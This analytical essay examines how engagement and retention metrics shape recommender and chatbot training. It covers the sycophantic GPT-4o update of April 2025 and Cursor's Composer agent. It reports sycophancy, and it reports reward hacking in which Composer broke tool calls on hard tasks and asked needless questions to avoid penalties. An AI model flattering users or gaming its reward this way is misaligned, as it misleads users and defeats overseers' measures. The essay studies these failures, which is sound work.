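In a simulation based on *KuaiSim*, the average absence was 1.50 days with the new method and 1.79 with RLUR. Removing the immediate rewards made absences 4.7% longer. That is weak evidence about real people, because the simulator is built to make users more likely to return the next day when their immediate reactions are better.

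Liu and colleagues also ran live A/B tests at two stages of a video platform's ranking system. At the first stage, where the method replaced fixed weights, next-day retention rose by 0.015% overall and by 0.069% among less active users, while watch time rose by 0.56%. At the second stage, where it replaced another reinforcement learner, the overall change in retention was not statistically significant, but retention among less active users rose by 0.056%. Less active users therefore benefited even though the reciprocal emphasizes frequent visitors.

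### Pinterest's same-day rewards

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, trains its recommenders on what users do later in the same session or day instead of waiting for return visits (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). These "downstream rewards" are surrogates for retention. A user's last session before leaving for good also produces these rewards, so the system can learn from that session too.

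To find suitable surrogates, the researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour on a given day that predicted someone would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active. The target covers a fixed two-week window, so people who never returned count as failures instead of disappearing from the data.

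The researchers divided the count of each action by the number of images shown, then compared the result with the user's own recent habits. After this adjustment, lightly browsing many kinds of content predicted lower activity, although it had seemed to be a good sign before. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth still predicted higher activity. The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one user who became more active and one who didn't, the model would rank them correctly 65% to 70% of the time.

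Pinterest developed three kinds of reward:

- The reward for deeper sessions adds up later saves, downloads or screenshots, with less weight on actions further from the original recommendation.
- The penalty for shallow views applies when someone enlarges an image, closes it almost immediately and does nothing valuable afterwards.
- The reward for new interests applies when someone engages with an image unlike anything in their established interests.

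For the first two, a model predicts the later behaviour for each candidate image, and the system adds the prediction to the ranking score with a positive or negative weight. For the third, the system gives examples of new interests double weight in training.

In A/B tests lasting three to four weeks, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. The penalty for shallow views initially applied to all users' views under one second. This improved the home feed's overall metrics, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. Their views of between half a second and one second often led to something useful, so the penalty was discouraging good recommendations. The team lowered the limit for these users to half a second, and a month-long test then showed positive trends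 in daily and weekly users among both less active and more active users.

The first version shows that labeling every session doesn't guarantee a good surrogate. The researchers found that people returned a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, but they acknowledge that the comparison is observational. Keen users may simply have longer sessions and return sooner.

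Kuaishou has also used a faster signal. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer recommender that learns from how long people play each video, compared with how long they played other videos of similar length. The developers chose playing time because it is available for almost every video and correlates closely with time spent in the app and activity over seven days. This reward doesn't depend on a return visit, but it again relies on a correlation between immediate behaviour and later use.

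### Satisfaction or habit

Cai et al. and Zou et al. both treat returning sooner or more often as a sign of satisfaction. A return visit is a more plausible sign of satisfaction than a click, because someone who returns the next day already knows what the app is like. In the Facebook and Bing examples, later visits revealed problems that early activity had hidden.

But people also open apps out of habit or boredom, or in response to a notification. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), another Pinterest study, treats returns to saved content as a frequent sign of satisfaction but notes that their triggers are hard to determine. The length of an absence is also an odd measure of benefit. Suppose someone watches videos for an hour every evening and then switches to watching for 20 minutes three times a day. Their average absence falls from 23 hours to less than 8, even though they watch for just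 as long in total and may be more distracted.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models the difference between impulsive and considered use within a session. After each item, there is some chance that the user's considered self will gain nothing more from the session. The impulsive self may still continue, with probability p each time. The expected number of extra items is p/(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.2 and 4 for p = 0.8. A platform could therefore increase use by making its content appeal more to impulse, without the user gaining anything from the extra items. The model doesn't cover return visits, but a habit of opening the app could similarly add visits that don't benefit the user.

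Kuaishou's results don't show whether the extra app opens came from better videos or stronger habits. Cai and colleagues report no survey that asked people whether their visits were worthwhile.

In preliminary findings on TikTok, the European Commission said the company had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including how often users open the app. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission published these findings in February 2026 and that TikTok called them "categorically false". The findings concern TikTok's design and don't show that Kuaishou's users are addicted, but they are a reason not to treat every additional visit as a benefit.

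In November 2026, the Commission issued further preliminary findings about TikTok's recommendations. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants the company to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences. TikTok also disputes these findings. Explicit preferences could help separate what people want from what they do out of habit, but like viewing time, they come only from people who still use the app.

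## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the use of return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI learns what users think of ChatGPT partly from their ratings of its answers and partly from whether they come back. In April 2025, both signals favoured a new version that flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained that version partly on ratings and had chosen it over the alternatives partly because of return visits.

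### From launch to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, and the company A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

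Staff also talked to each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account, in which some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the people who tried it in the A/B test liked it.

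The release began on April 24 and reached everyone on April 25. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On April 27 OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began a rollback to GG, a version from late March. The rollback took about 24 hours. GG was sycophantic too, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged, but the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

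The complaints don't prove that most users disliked HH, because people who complain in public are a self-selected group. Repeated exposure may explain part of the gap between the test and the reaction, since someone can enjoy one flattering answer and be tired of them after fifty. OpenAI conceded in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

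### The thumbs-up reward

During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o writes answers to prompts, and software scores each answer with several reward signals. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

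OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had. It does say that staff test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model, which could let such a problem through. Each adjustment in the April update, which also involved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, had looked beneficial alone.

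Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, and two adjustments each add 1.2 points to flattering answers. Either adjustment alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.8 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI evaluates the combined model before launch, but it had no test for sycophancy at that stage.

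Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that its training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This is the best-supported explanation, though neither they nor OpenAI describe a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings. In a further explanation quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

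OpenAI had trained on users' preferences before. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and their choices became training data for GPT-4o. Early versions that relied heavily on this method were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they like. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

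### Who is missing from each signal

Ratings and return visits leave out different people and outcomes, though accounts of the episode often treat them as a single kind of user approval.

| | Ratings | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the April update | Training, and comparing versions in the A/B test | Comparing versions in the A/B test |
| Time of recording | Straight after an answer | A day or more later |
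| People left out | Those who never rate answers | Those who left before the test began |
| Outcomes left out | Everything that happens after the rating | Departures after the test, and any harm that doesn't stop someone coming back |

The evidence that OpenAI used return visits as a measure of success comes from the Times. OpenAI's own account of its A/B tests mentions ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but not return visits.

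If people who never rate answers dislike flattery more than people who do, the ratings exaggerated its appeal. This is possible, but neither OpenAI nor the Times gives evidence on the opinions of people who don't rate. The failure also doesn't depend on a difference between the two groups. Suppose 100 people describe the same poor business plan to ChatGPT, and 90 would give a thumbs-up to praise but only 60 to an honest assessment. Even if all 100 rate the answer, the reward favours praise. They rate the answer before putting any money into the business, so collecting more ratings at that moment would not help.

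If OpenAI kept everyone in their assigned group during the A/B test, a person who gave up on HH after one day would still count as not returning. But the test could not measure how many people would have tired of HH after it ended. Nobody knows that number, because OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days.

Missing users could therefore have contributed to the mistake, but there is no evidence that they caused it. Much better evidence supports a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy and its managers overruled the people who had noticed the problem. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Feedback delay doesn't explain the launch either, because Model Behavior raised its concern beforehand and the public noticed the same thing in less than two days.

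### Harmed users who kept coming back

Delay matters much more for the harm that came to light over the following months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of the harm that spring and summer involved other versions.

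In the earlier examples, people the system served badly left, so it stopped collecting data about them. But some of the people worst affected by ChatGPT came back every day, often for hours. A metric based on daily return visits counts each of those days as a success. If one of these users dies, the log looks the same as if they had stopped using ChatGPT for any other reason.

Counting departed users as zero corrects product experiments that look only at active users, but it doesn't correct this error, because the harmed users are still active. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two versions, and 500 return the next day under the old one. The new version brings back ten more people because it is more useful and five more because they are becoming dependent on it, but it irritates three into leaving, so its score is 512 returning users. Each person who is becoming dependent raises the score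 as much as each person the new version helped, when they should lower it.

Harm this rare is also hard to detect in an average return rate. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. If a new version made all 70 return every day, or made them all stop returning, the overall return rate would change by at most 0.07 percentage points. OpenAI could find these people only by looking for signs of distress in their conversations. In the spring of 2025, its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

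These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. OpenAI and others consider it unsettled how much chatbots contribute and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. But OpenAI had early reason to have doubts about heavy use. It had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This correlation may exist only because lonely or distressed people use ChatGPT more, and some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

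The findings appeared in March 2025, a month before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers considered prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the idea lapsed for months. Heavy use and daily return are different measurements, since someone can open ChatGPT every morning for two minutes, but a person in crisis who talks to it for hours every day scores highly on both.

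### A/B testing as a weak form of optimization

Training on ratings changed GPT-4o directly. There is no evidence that return visits were ever part of the training reward, but choosing versions by return visits can push a model in a similar direction. Each update is a variation on the current model, and the company keeps it if return visits increase. After many updates, the changes that remain are the ones that brought people back, whatever their designers intended. Natural selection works in much the same way, as does the simplest kind of reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0, in which a rewarded attempt changes the model and an unrewarded one does not.

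Repeatedly choosing the model with the most return visits could make a chatbot more flattering, even if nobody at the company wanted that. As a rough example, suppose a company tests five candidate models that differ by chance in return visits and flattery, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.5. If both traits follow a normal distribution, the best of the five will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for return visits, and so about 0.58 above the mean for flattery. Five such rounds, each starting from the previous winner with the same amount of variation, would raise flattery by about 2.9 standard deviations.

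The same calculation applies to helpfulness. If people mostly return to the candidates that help them, selection by return visits makes the model more helpful, so the effect depends on why people return. Making a model more useful is harder than making it agree with people, end every answer with another question, or hide its ignorance so that users don't try a rival. Model Behavior's complaints about HH resemble the first two.

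Choosing updates by A/B test is a weak form of optimization. A test that accepts or rejects an update yields one bit of information, and choosing one candidate out of five yields a little over two. Training, by contrast, can draw on millions of individual judgments. A/B tests have therefore probably had only a small effect on how chatbots behave so far, though that could change if companies test many more versions. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B-testing software.

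The HH episode supports the argument only to a limited extent. Training on ratings seems to have produced the flattery, and the A/B test then selected the candidate that had it. Test users also preferred HH's answers, so it might have won even if return visits had not been measured. Selection still mattered, because favourable test results outweighed the objection from the one team that had identified the fault.

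### OpenAI's defence of return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI defends its use of return visits but rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It tracks return visits over a day, a week and a month, and treats them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

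This argument is reasonable for most uses, but it depends on people finding out when an answer was bad. Someone who gets a bad explanation of a lab result may learn from a doctor that it was wrong and stop asking ChatGPT about such things. A person whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed does not know the answers were bad, and may return because of them.

The length of the period over which returns are counted also matters. Someone who needs help twice a month will have a low daily return rate however good the answers are, while someone who relies on ChatGPT for company will have a high one. A monthly measure would count both as having returned.

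After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, rely more on hands-on testing, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. The last promise most directly addresses what went wrong in April. By August the company had changed how it used feedback, and ChatGPT had begun suggesting breaks during long sessions. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model that month, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

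Long-term satisfaction may not be enough to identify a harmful model, as the later history of GPT-4o shows. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and their protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima said this was partly because the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including several against the retirement. One man credited the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt and helping him repair his relationship with his parents.

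People like him would have given GPT-4o high ratings after months of use, and some of them may well have benefited. But their satisfaction is not evidence about the people the same model harmed, including those who were both satisfied and harmed. OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chatted with GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

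### Pressure to raise daily use

Daily use became more important to OpenAI after the episode. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Platformer reported in December that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

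In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals" to achieve goals such as a place at the top of LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues quote someone who worked on GPT-4o as saying that training on such signals had given daily users a "'wow' bump". OpenAI told them that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

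A company can pursue more daily users while limiting the weight of ratings in training. But a growth target makes it harder to keep the promise about blocking launches. If a team like Model Behavior objects to the candidate with the highest daily return rate, rejecting that candidate also means giving up progress towards the 5% target.

### What chatbot makers said about their measures in 2026

In January, as it prepared to show ads, OpenAI pledged in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It made no such pledge there about return visits. The same month, it announced that its daily and weekly user numbers continued to reach all-time highs. When it raised $122 billion in March, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and told investors that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the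 next largest AI app. Reporting a number to investors gives managers a reason to want it to rise, but doesn't prove that the company trains on it or uses it to choose models.

The time users spent with its product was an explicit goal at xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Two people told the reporters that Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. The Post also obtained the written instructions for Grok's companion characters. One character was to be extremely jealous and expect the user's undivided adoration, and another was to offer a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. Staff wrote these ways of holding people's attention into the instructions, so the company did not need a learning process to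 discover them. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions.

Other public figures only count users. Tech Digest reported more than 750 million monthly users for Google's Gemini at the end of 2025. Chowdhry's *SpaceX* reports that a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which had bought xAI, listed about 117 million for Grok in March 2026. Monthly counts include people who open a chatbot once, so they are a poor measure of how much people depend on it.

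Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber churn remained a challenge. Companies usually respond to churn by trying to bring people back more often, which makes it important to know why people return.

In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards.

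These disclosures and allegations don't show how much weight OpenAI now gives return visits when it decides whether to release a new version. Internal records could settle the question. In June a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for documents on subjects including user engagement and retention, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026).

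## AI agents trained only on the attempts that receive a score

OpenAI uses A/B tests to choose between finished versions of ChatGPT, while Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files and running commands. An agent run is one complete attempt, from instruction to final result. A run can contribute to training only if it receives a score, and the agent's behaviour can affect whether it receives one.

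### Composer's five-hour cycle

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that the computer in such a simulation is much easier to imitate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains on real users, in a repeated cycle:

1. Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
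2. The software converts these responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all of the model's parameters.
4. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

Most users react to a suggested edit within an hour, so feedback delay is short and nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make it easier to train a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

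In an A/B test, this training improved Composer 1.5 on all three measures that Cursor reports. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the length of the test.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's training on live users.

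The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

The second involved edits, which determine part of the reward. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and without intervention the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate, though it doesn't describe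 the new formula.

In both cases, Composer replaced a probable bad outcome with a missing one, as the irritating Version B did in the first section's example.

### Why discarding an attempt is not neutral

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid the penalty. No foresight is necessary, as a model with two options shows. On each task, the agent either makes a valid attempt or a broken call. A softmax policy gives each option a preference score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities. The chance of a broken call is

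q = exp(z_broken)/[exp(z_broken) + exp(z_valid)]

Policy-gradient training, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, changes the scores after each attempt in proportion to its reward. After a valid attempt, the changes are

- z_valid rises by step size × reward × q
- z_broken falls by the same amount

If the attempt fails and the reward is −1, both signs flip. The valid option becomes less likely, and because the two probabilities add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. With q = 10% and a step size of 0.5, one failed attempt raises q to 10.9%. When the agent makes a broken call, the software discards the example, so the call earns no reward or penalty and the probabilities don't change.

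A success has the opposite effect, so the direction depends on how often valid attempts succeed. Averaged over many tasks,

change in (z_broken − z_valid) = −2 × step size × q(1 − q) × average reward of a valid attempt

Suppose valid attempts at a hard task succeed 20% of the time, with rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, so their average reward is −0.6. If each task moved the scores by the average amount, q, the probability of a broken call, would pass 50% after 23 tasks and 90% after 45, by which point the share of tasks completed would have dropped from 18% to about 2%. On an easy task with an 80% success rate, the average reward is +0.6 and broken calls become rarer. An agent that can tell hard tasks from easy ones will end up breaking its calls only on the hard ones, as Composer did.

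Scoring a broken call −1 also fixes the problem in this model, because a valid attempt at the hard task averages −0.6, which is higher. A valid attempt loses this advantage only on tasks where every valid attempt fails. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's separate simulated training penalizes poor tool calls and, in some cases, checks them more strictly than the released product does.

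### A baseline computed from the kept attempts

Most training methods subtract a baseline, such as an average reward, from each reward to get the advantage. Training makes attempts with rewards above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. An attempt with an advantage of zero changes nothing, and neither does a discarded attempt. Discarding an attempt therefore has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines the effective reward for a broken call.

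Without a baseline, a broken call counts as 0. That is better than −0.6, which is why it spread in the example.

The baseline can instead be the average score of the kept attempts at the same task. A broken call then counts as a valid attempt with an average score. The updates from successes and failures cancel exactly, so on average training makes broken calls neither more nor less likely.

Cursor's simulated training makes several attempts at each task, so it can compare them this way, but a live request normally produces only one attempt. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for single attempts, which subtracts the average reward of a batch of runs at different tasks from each run's reward. If successes earn 1, failures earn 0 and 60% of the runs succeed, each success gets an advantage of +0.4 and each failure gets −0.6.

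If the software leaves broken calls out of that average, a broken call counts as an average attempt at an average task. It pays off on any task that is harder than average, and the average rises as the hard tasks disappear from the data. Suppose easy, medium and hard tasks are equally common and valid attempts succeed 90%, 60% and 20% of the time:

| Tasks on which the agent breaks its calls | Average reward of kept attempts | Share of all tasks completed |
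|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 57% |
| Hard | 0.75 | 50% |
| Hard and medium | 0.90 | 30% |

At first, a valid attempt at a medium task is worth 0.60, slightly more than the baseline of 0.57, so broken calls become rarer on medium tasks. Once the hard tasks have dropped out of the scored attempts, the baseline is 0.75, and training favors broken calls on medium tasks too. The average reward rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

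Cursor has not published its estimator, the formula that turns live rewards into updates. The behaviour it reports fits an estimator with no baseline, or with a baseline averaged across tasks, better than one with a baseline averaged within each task. In this simple model, a within-task baseline would not have favoured broken calls. A real agent chooses among a huge number of outputs, and what it learns on one task carries over to others, so the simple model explains the direction of the change but can't predict its speed.

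### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit every step between the user's reaction and the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each hack reveals a flaw to fix.

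Live use does produce evidence that a simulation lacks. For example, a user can complain about a fault that no engineer thought to test for. But users' reactions can only correct the training if they reach it. When Composer broke a tool call, the user may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had thrown the example away. The claim that a higher reward means a better model also holds only if the reward is right, and it was wrong in both cases.

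Cursor's published measures could also miss the second hack. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 60 call for safe edits that persist 95% of the time and 40 call for risky edits that persist half the time. If the agent makes all 100 edits, 77 persist. If it asks a question instead of making each risky edit, 57 of 60 persist. The persistence rate per edit rises from 77% to 95%, but users get 20 fewer lasting edits. Latency could improve too, because asking a question is probably faster than editing several files. Cursor doesn't say whether it calculates persistence per edit or per request, and there is no evidence that the hack was present during the A/B test.

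Messages from dissatisfied users are a better check, since a user who wanted code and got a needless question may complain. But a user who gives up and writes the code by hand, or switches to another agent, sends no message. An edit can also persist because nobody has noticed its flaws yet.

Simulated training is easier to inspect than the argument suggests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor's researchers monitor it for unexpected behaviour and add new rewards when problems appear. They found the model writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at times using none of its tools except the terminal. In both simulated and live training, then, engineers found problems by watching what the agent did as well as its score, but in live training paying customers use the faulty version until someone notices.

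### Short runs finish first

Outcomes can also go missing because of how developers schedule training. Each training step needs a batch of finished runs, and some runs take much longer than others. *Forge*, a description of the Chinese company MiniMax's training system, gives a range from seconds for a simple request to hours for a long chain of reasoning. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on Alibaba's system, cites findings that generating runs takes over 70% of training time and that the longest responses can be more than 20 times the median length. If every machine waits for the slowest run, most of them sit idle.

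A simple way to save time is to start more runs than the batch needs, train on the first ones to finish and drop the rest. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, four short and four long. One of the short attempts succeeds, and three of the long ones do. The true success rate is 50%, but the rate among the first four attempts to finish is 25%. The covariance formula from the first section gives the same error of −25 percentage points.

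Dropping the long attempts also changes what the agent learns. With rewards of 1 and 0 and all eight attempts in the batch, the baseline is 0.5. The short attempts have a total advantage of −1 and the long ones +1, so training shifts the agent toward long, careful work. With only the four short attempts, the baseline is 0.25 and their advantages add up to zero. The agent gets no information that careful work succeeds three times as often. Dropping a long attempt has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.25, although long attempts average 0.75.

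This is the reverse of Composer's case. Discarding attempts prevents training from discouraging those that would have scored below the baseline, as the broken calls would have, and from reinforcing those that would have scored above it.

Letting the long runs finish and using them later removes most of the error. Suppose eight attempts with this mix start every hour, and short ones take one hour while long ones take five. For the first four hours only short runs finish, and the success rate in the data is 25%. From the fifth hour on, equal numbers of each finish and the rate is 50%. Late clicks at Twitter made up for missing ones in the same way. Real workloads are less regular, and MiniMax warns that training on runs in the order they finish produces batches of short, easy tasks first and clusters of hard ones later, a shift that makes training unstable.

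### Systems that keep the long runs

In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the system that the Chinese company Meituan used to train a 560-billion-parameter model. They object to dropping unfinished runs because doing so biases the batch towards short runs, which distorts any baseline computed from several attempts at the same task.

DORA keeps several versions of the model running at once. Training starts as soon as enough runs have finished. Unfinished runs continue under the version that started them and join a later batch, while new runs start under the latest version. An engineer limits how many versions can be active, and the system retires the oldest only after collecting all its runs. In a test on 128 processors, DORA handled 2.12 times as many tokens per second as a system that waited for every run, and in a separate test on 72 processors the average reward followed almost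 the same course over 100 training steps.

The records from Hu, Liu and colleagues, with 16 attempts per task, only partly support their claim that the long runs carry the most information. An attempt is most informative when other attempts at the same task had different results, and this variation was greatest on tasks that the model solved about half the time. Responses to those tasks were roughly 30% longer than those to the easiest tasks, so dropping long runs would remove a disproportionate share of these responses. But the longest responses came from the hardest tasks, where the results varied less than half as much. The comparison didn't include a system that drops unfinished runs, so it doesn't measure how much harm this does.

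The order in which responses finish can easily mislead, as the same records show. Responses that were one model version old when training used them had a success rate of 55.6%, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to harder tasks, whose responses take longer and so are more often out of date by the time they finish. The median older response was indeed 47% longer than the median fresh one. The gap nearly disappeared within groups of equally difficult tasks, but this is weak evidence because they defined difficulty by the success rate itself, so the rates within each group could hardly have differed much.

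The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, states that bias is greatest at the start of training. A model trained first on short runs could learn a false connection between length and reward. Upstage therefore generates several batches of runs before the first update, which gives long ones time to finish. At each step, the system sorts the waiting runs by length, divides them into as many groups as the batch has places, and takes the run closest to being out of date from each group.

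Upstage may still lose some long runs, because it discards a run if too small a share of its tokens came from recent versions of the model. Runs that span many updates are the most likely to be discarded. If the start of a run is too old but enough of the rest is recent, the system trains only on the recent part.

Upstage also discards runs that failed because of the environment, such as when a file system or container (the isolated workspace in which an agent runs) crashed. If more than half of the attempts at a task remain, it duplicates some of them to restore the group to its original size. Otherwise it drops the whole group. This is reasonable when the agent didn't cause the crash. But if an agent can cause one, for instance by filling up the memory, it can learn to crash on hard tasks to avoid being scored, as Composer did with broken tool calls. Upstage's system logs a reason for each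 failure, so preventing this depends on how well the system separates the agent's faults from the environment's.

### Runs cut off at a length limit

Even in systems that wait for slow runs, developers limit the number of tokens a run can use, and a run that reaches the limit ends without a final answer. If the deployed agent has the same limit, the run has failed. Otherwise its outcome is censored, because it might have succeeded with more tokens. Developers either score these runs as failures or use overlong filtering, which leaves them out of training.

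*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argued for excluding attempts cut off at the length limit from training. Penalizing sound reasoning just because it is long could make it harder for the model to learn which reasoning is valid. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition. Excluding the cut-off attempts raised its score from 30% to 36% and made training more stable.

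They also proposed a compromise, a gradual penalty for length. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally scores 1, so one with 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. With another change to the training method already in place, adding this penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%.

Several later groups found that filtering made responses longer. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2025) saw output length grow rapidly with filtering. They found that the gradual penalty did about as well as scoring cut-off runs as wrong, so they chose the latter because it was simpler. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that filtering brought no benefit and increased the share of runs over the limit. Many of these runs repeated themselves, and without a negative reward the model had no signal to stop. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025)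 found that on arithmetic puzzles, filtering produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest, but neither improved accuracy.

The length of the limit explains part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training in stages with rising limits. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model did better and gave shorter answers without filtering. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, filtering mostly removed responses that were repetitive or would never have ended.

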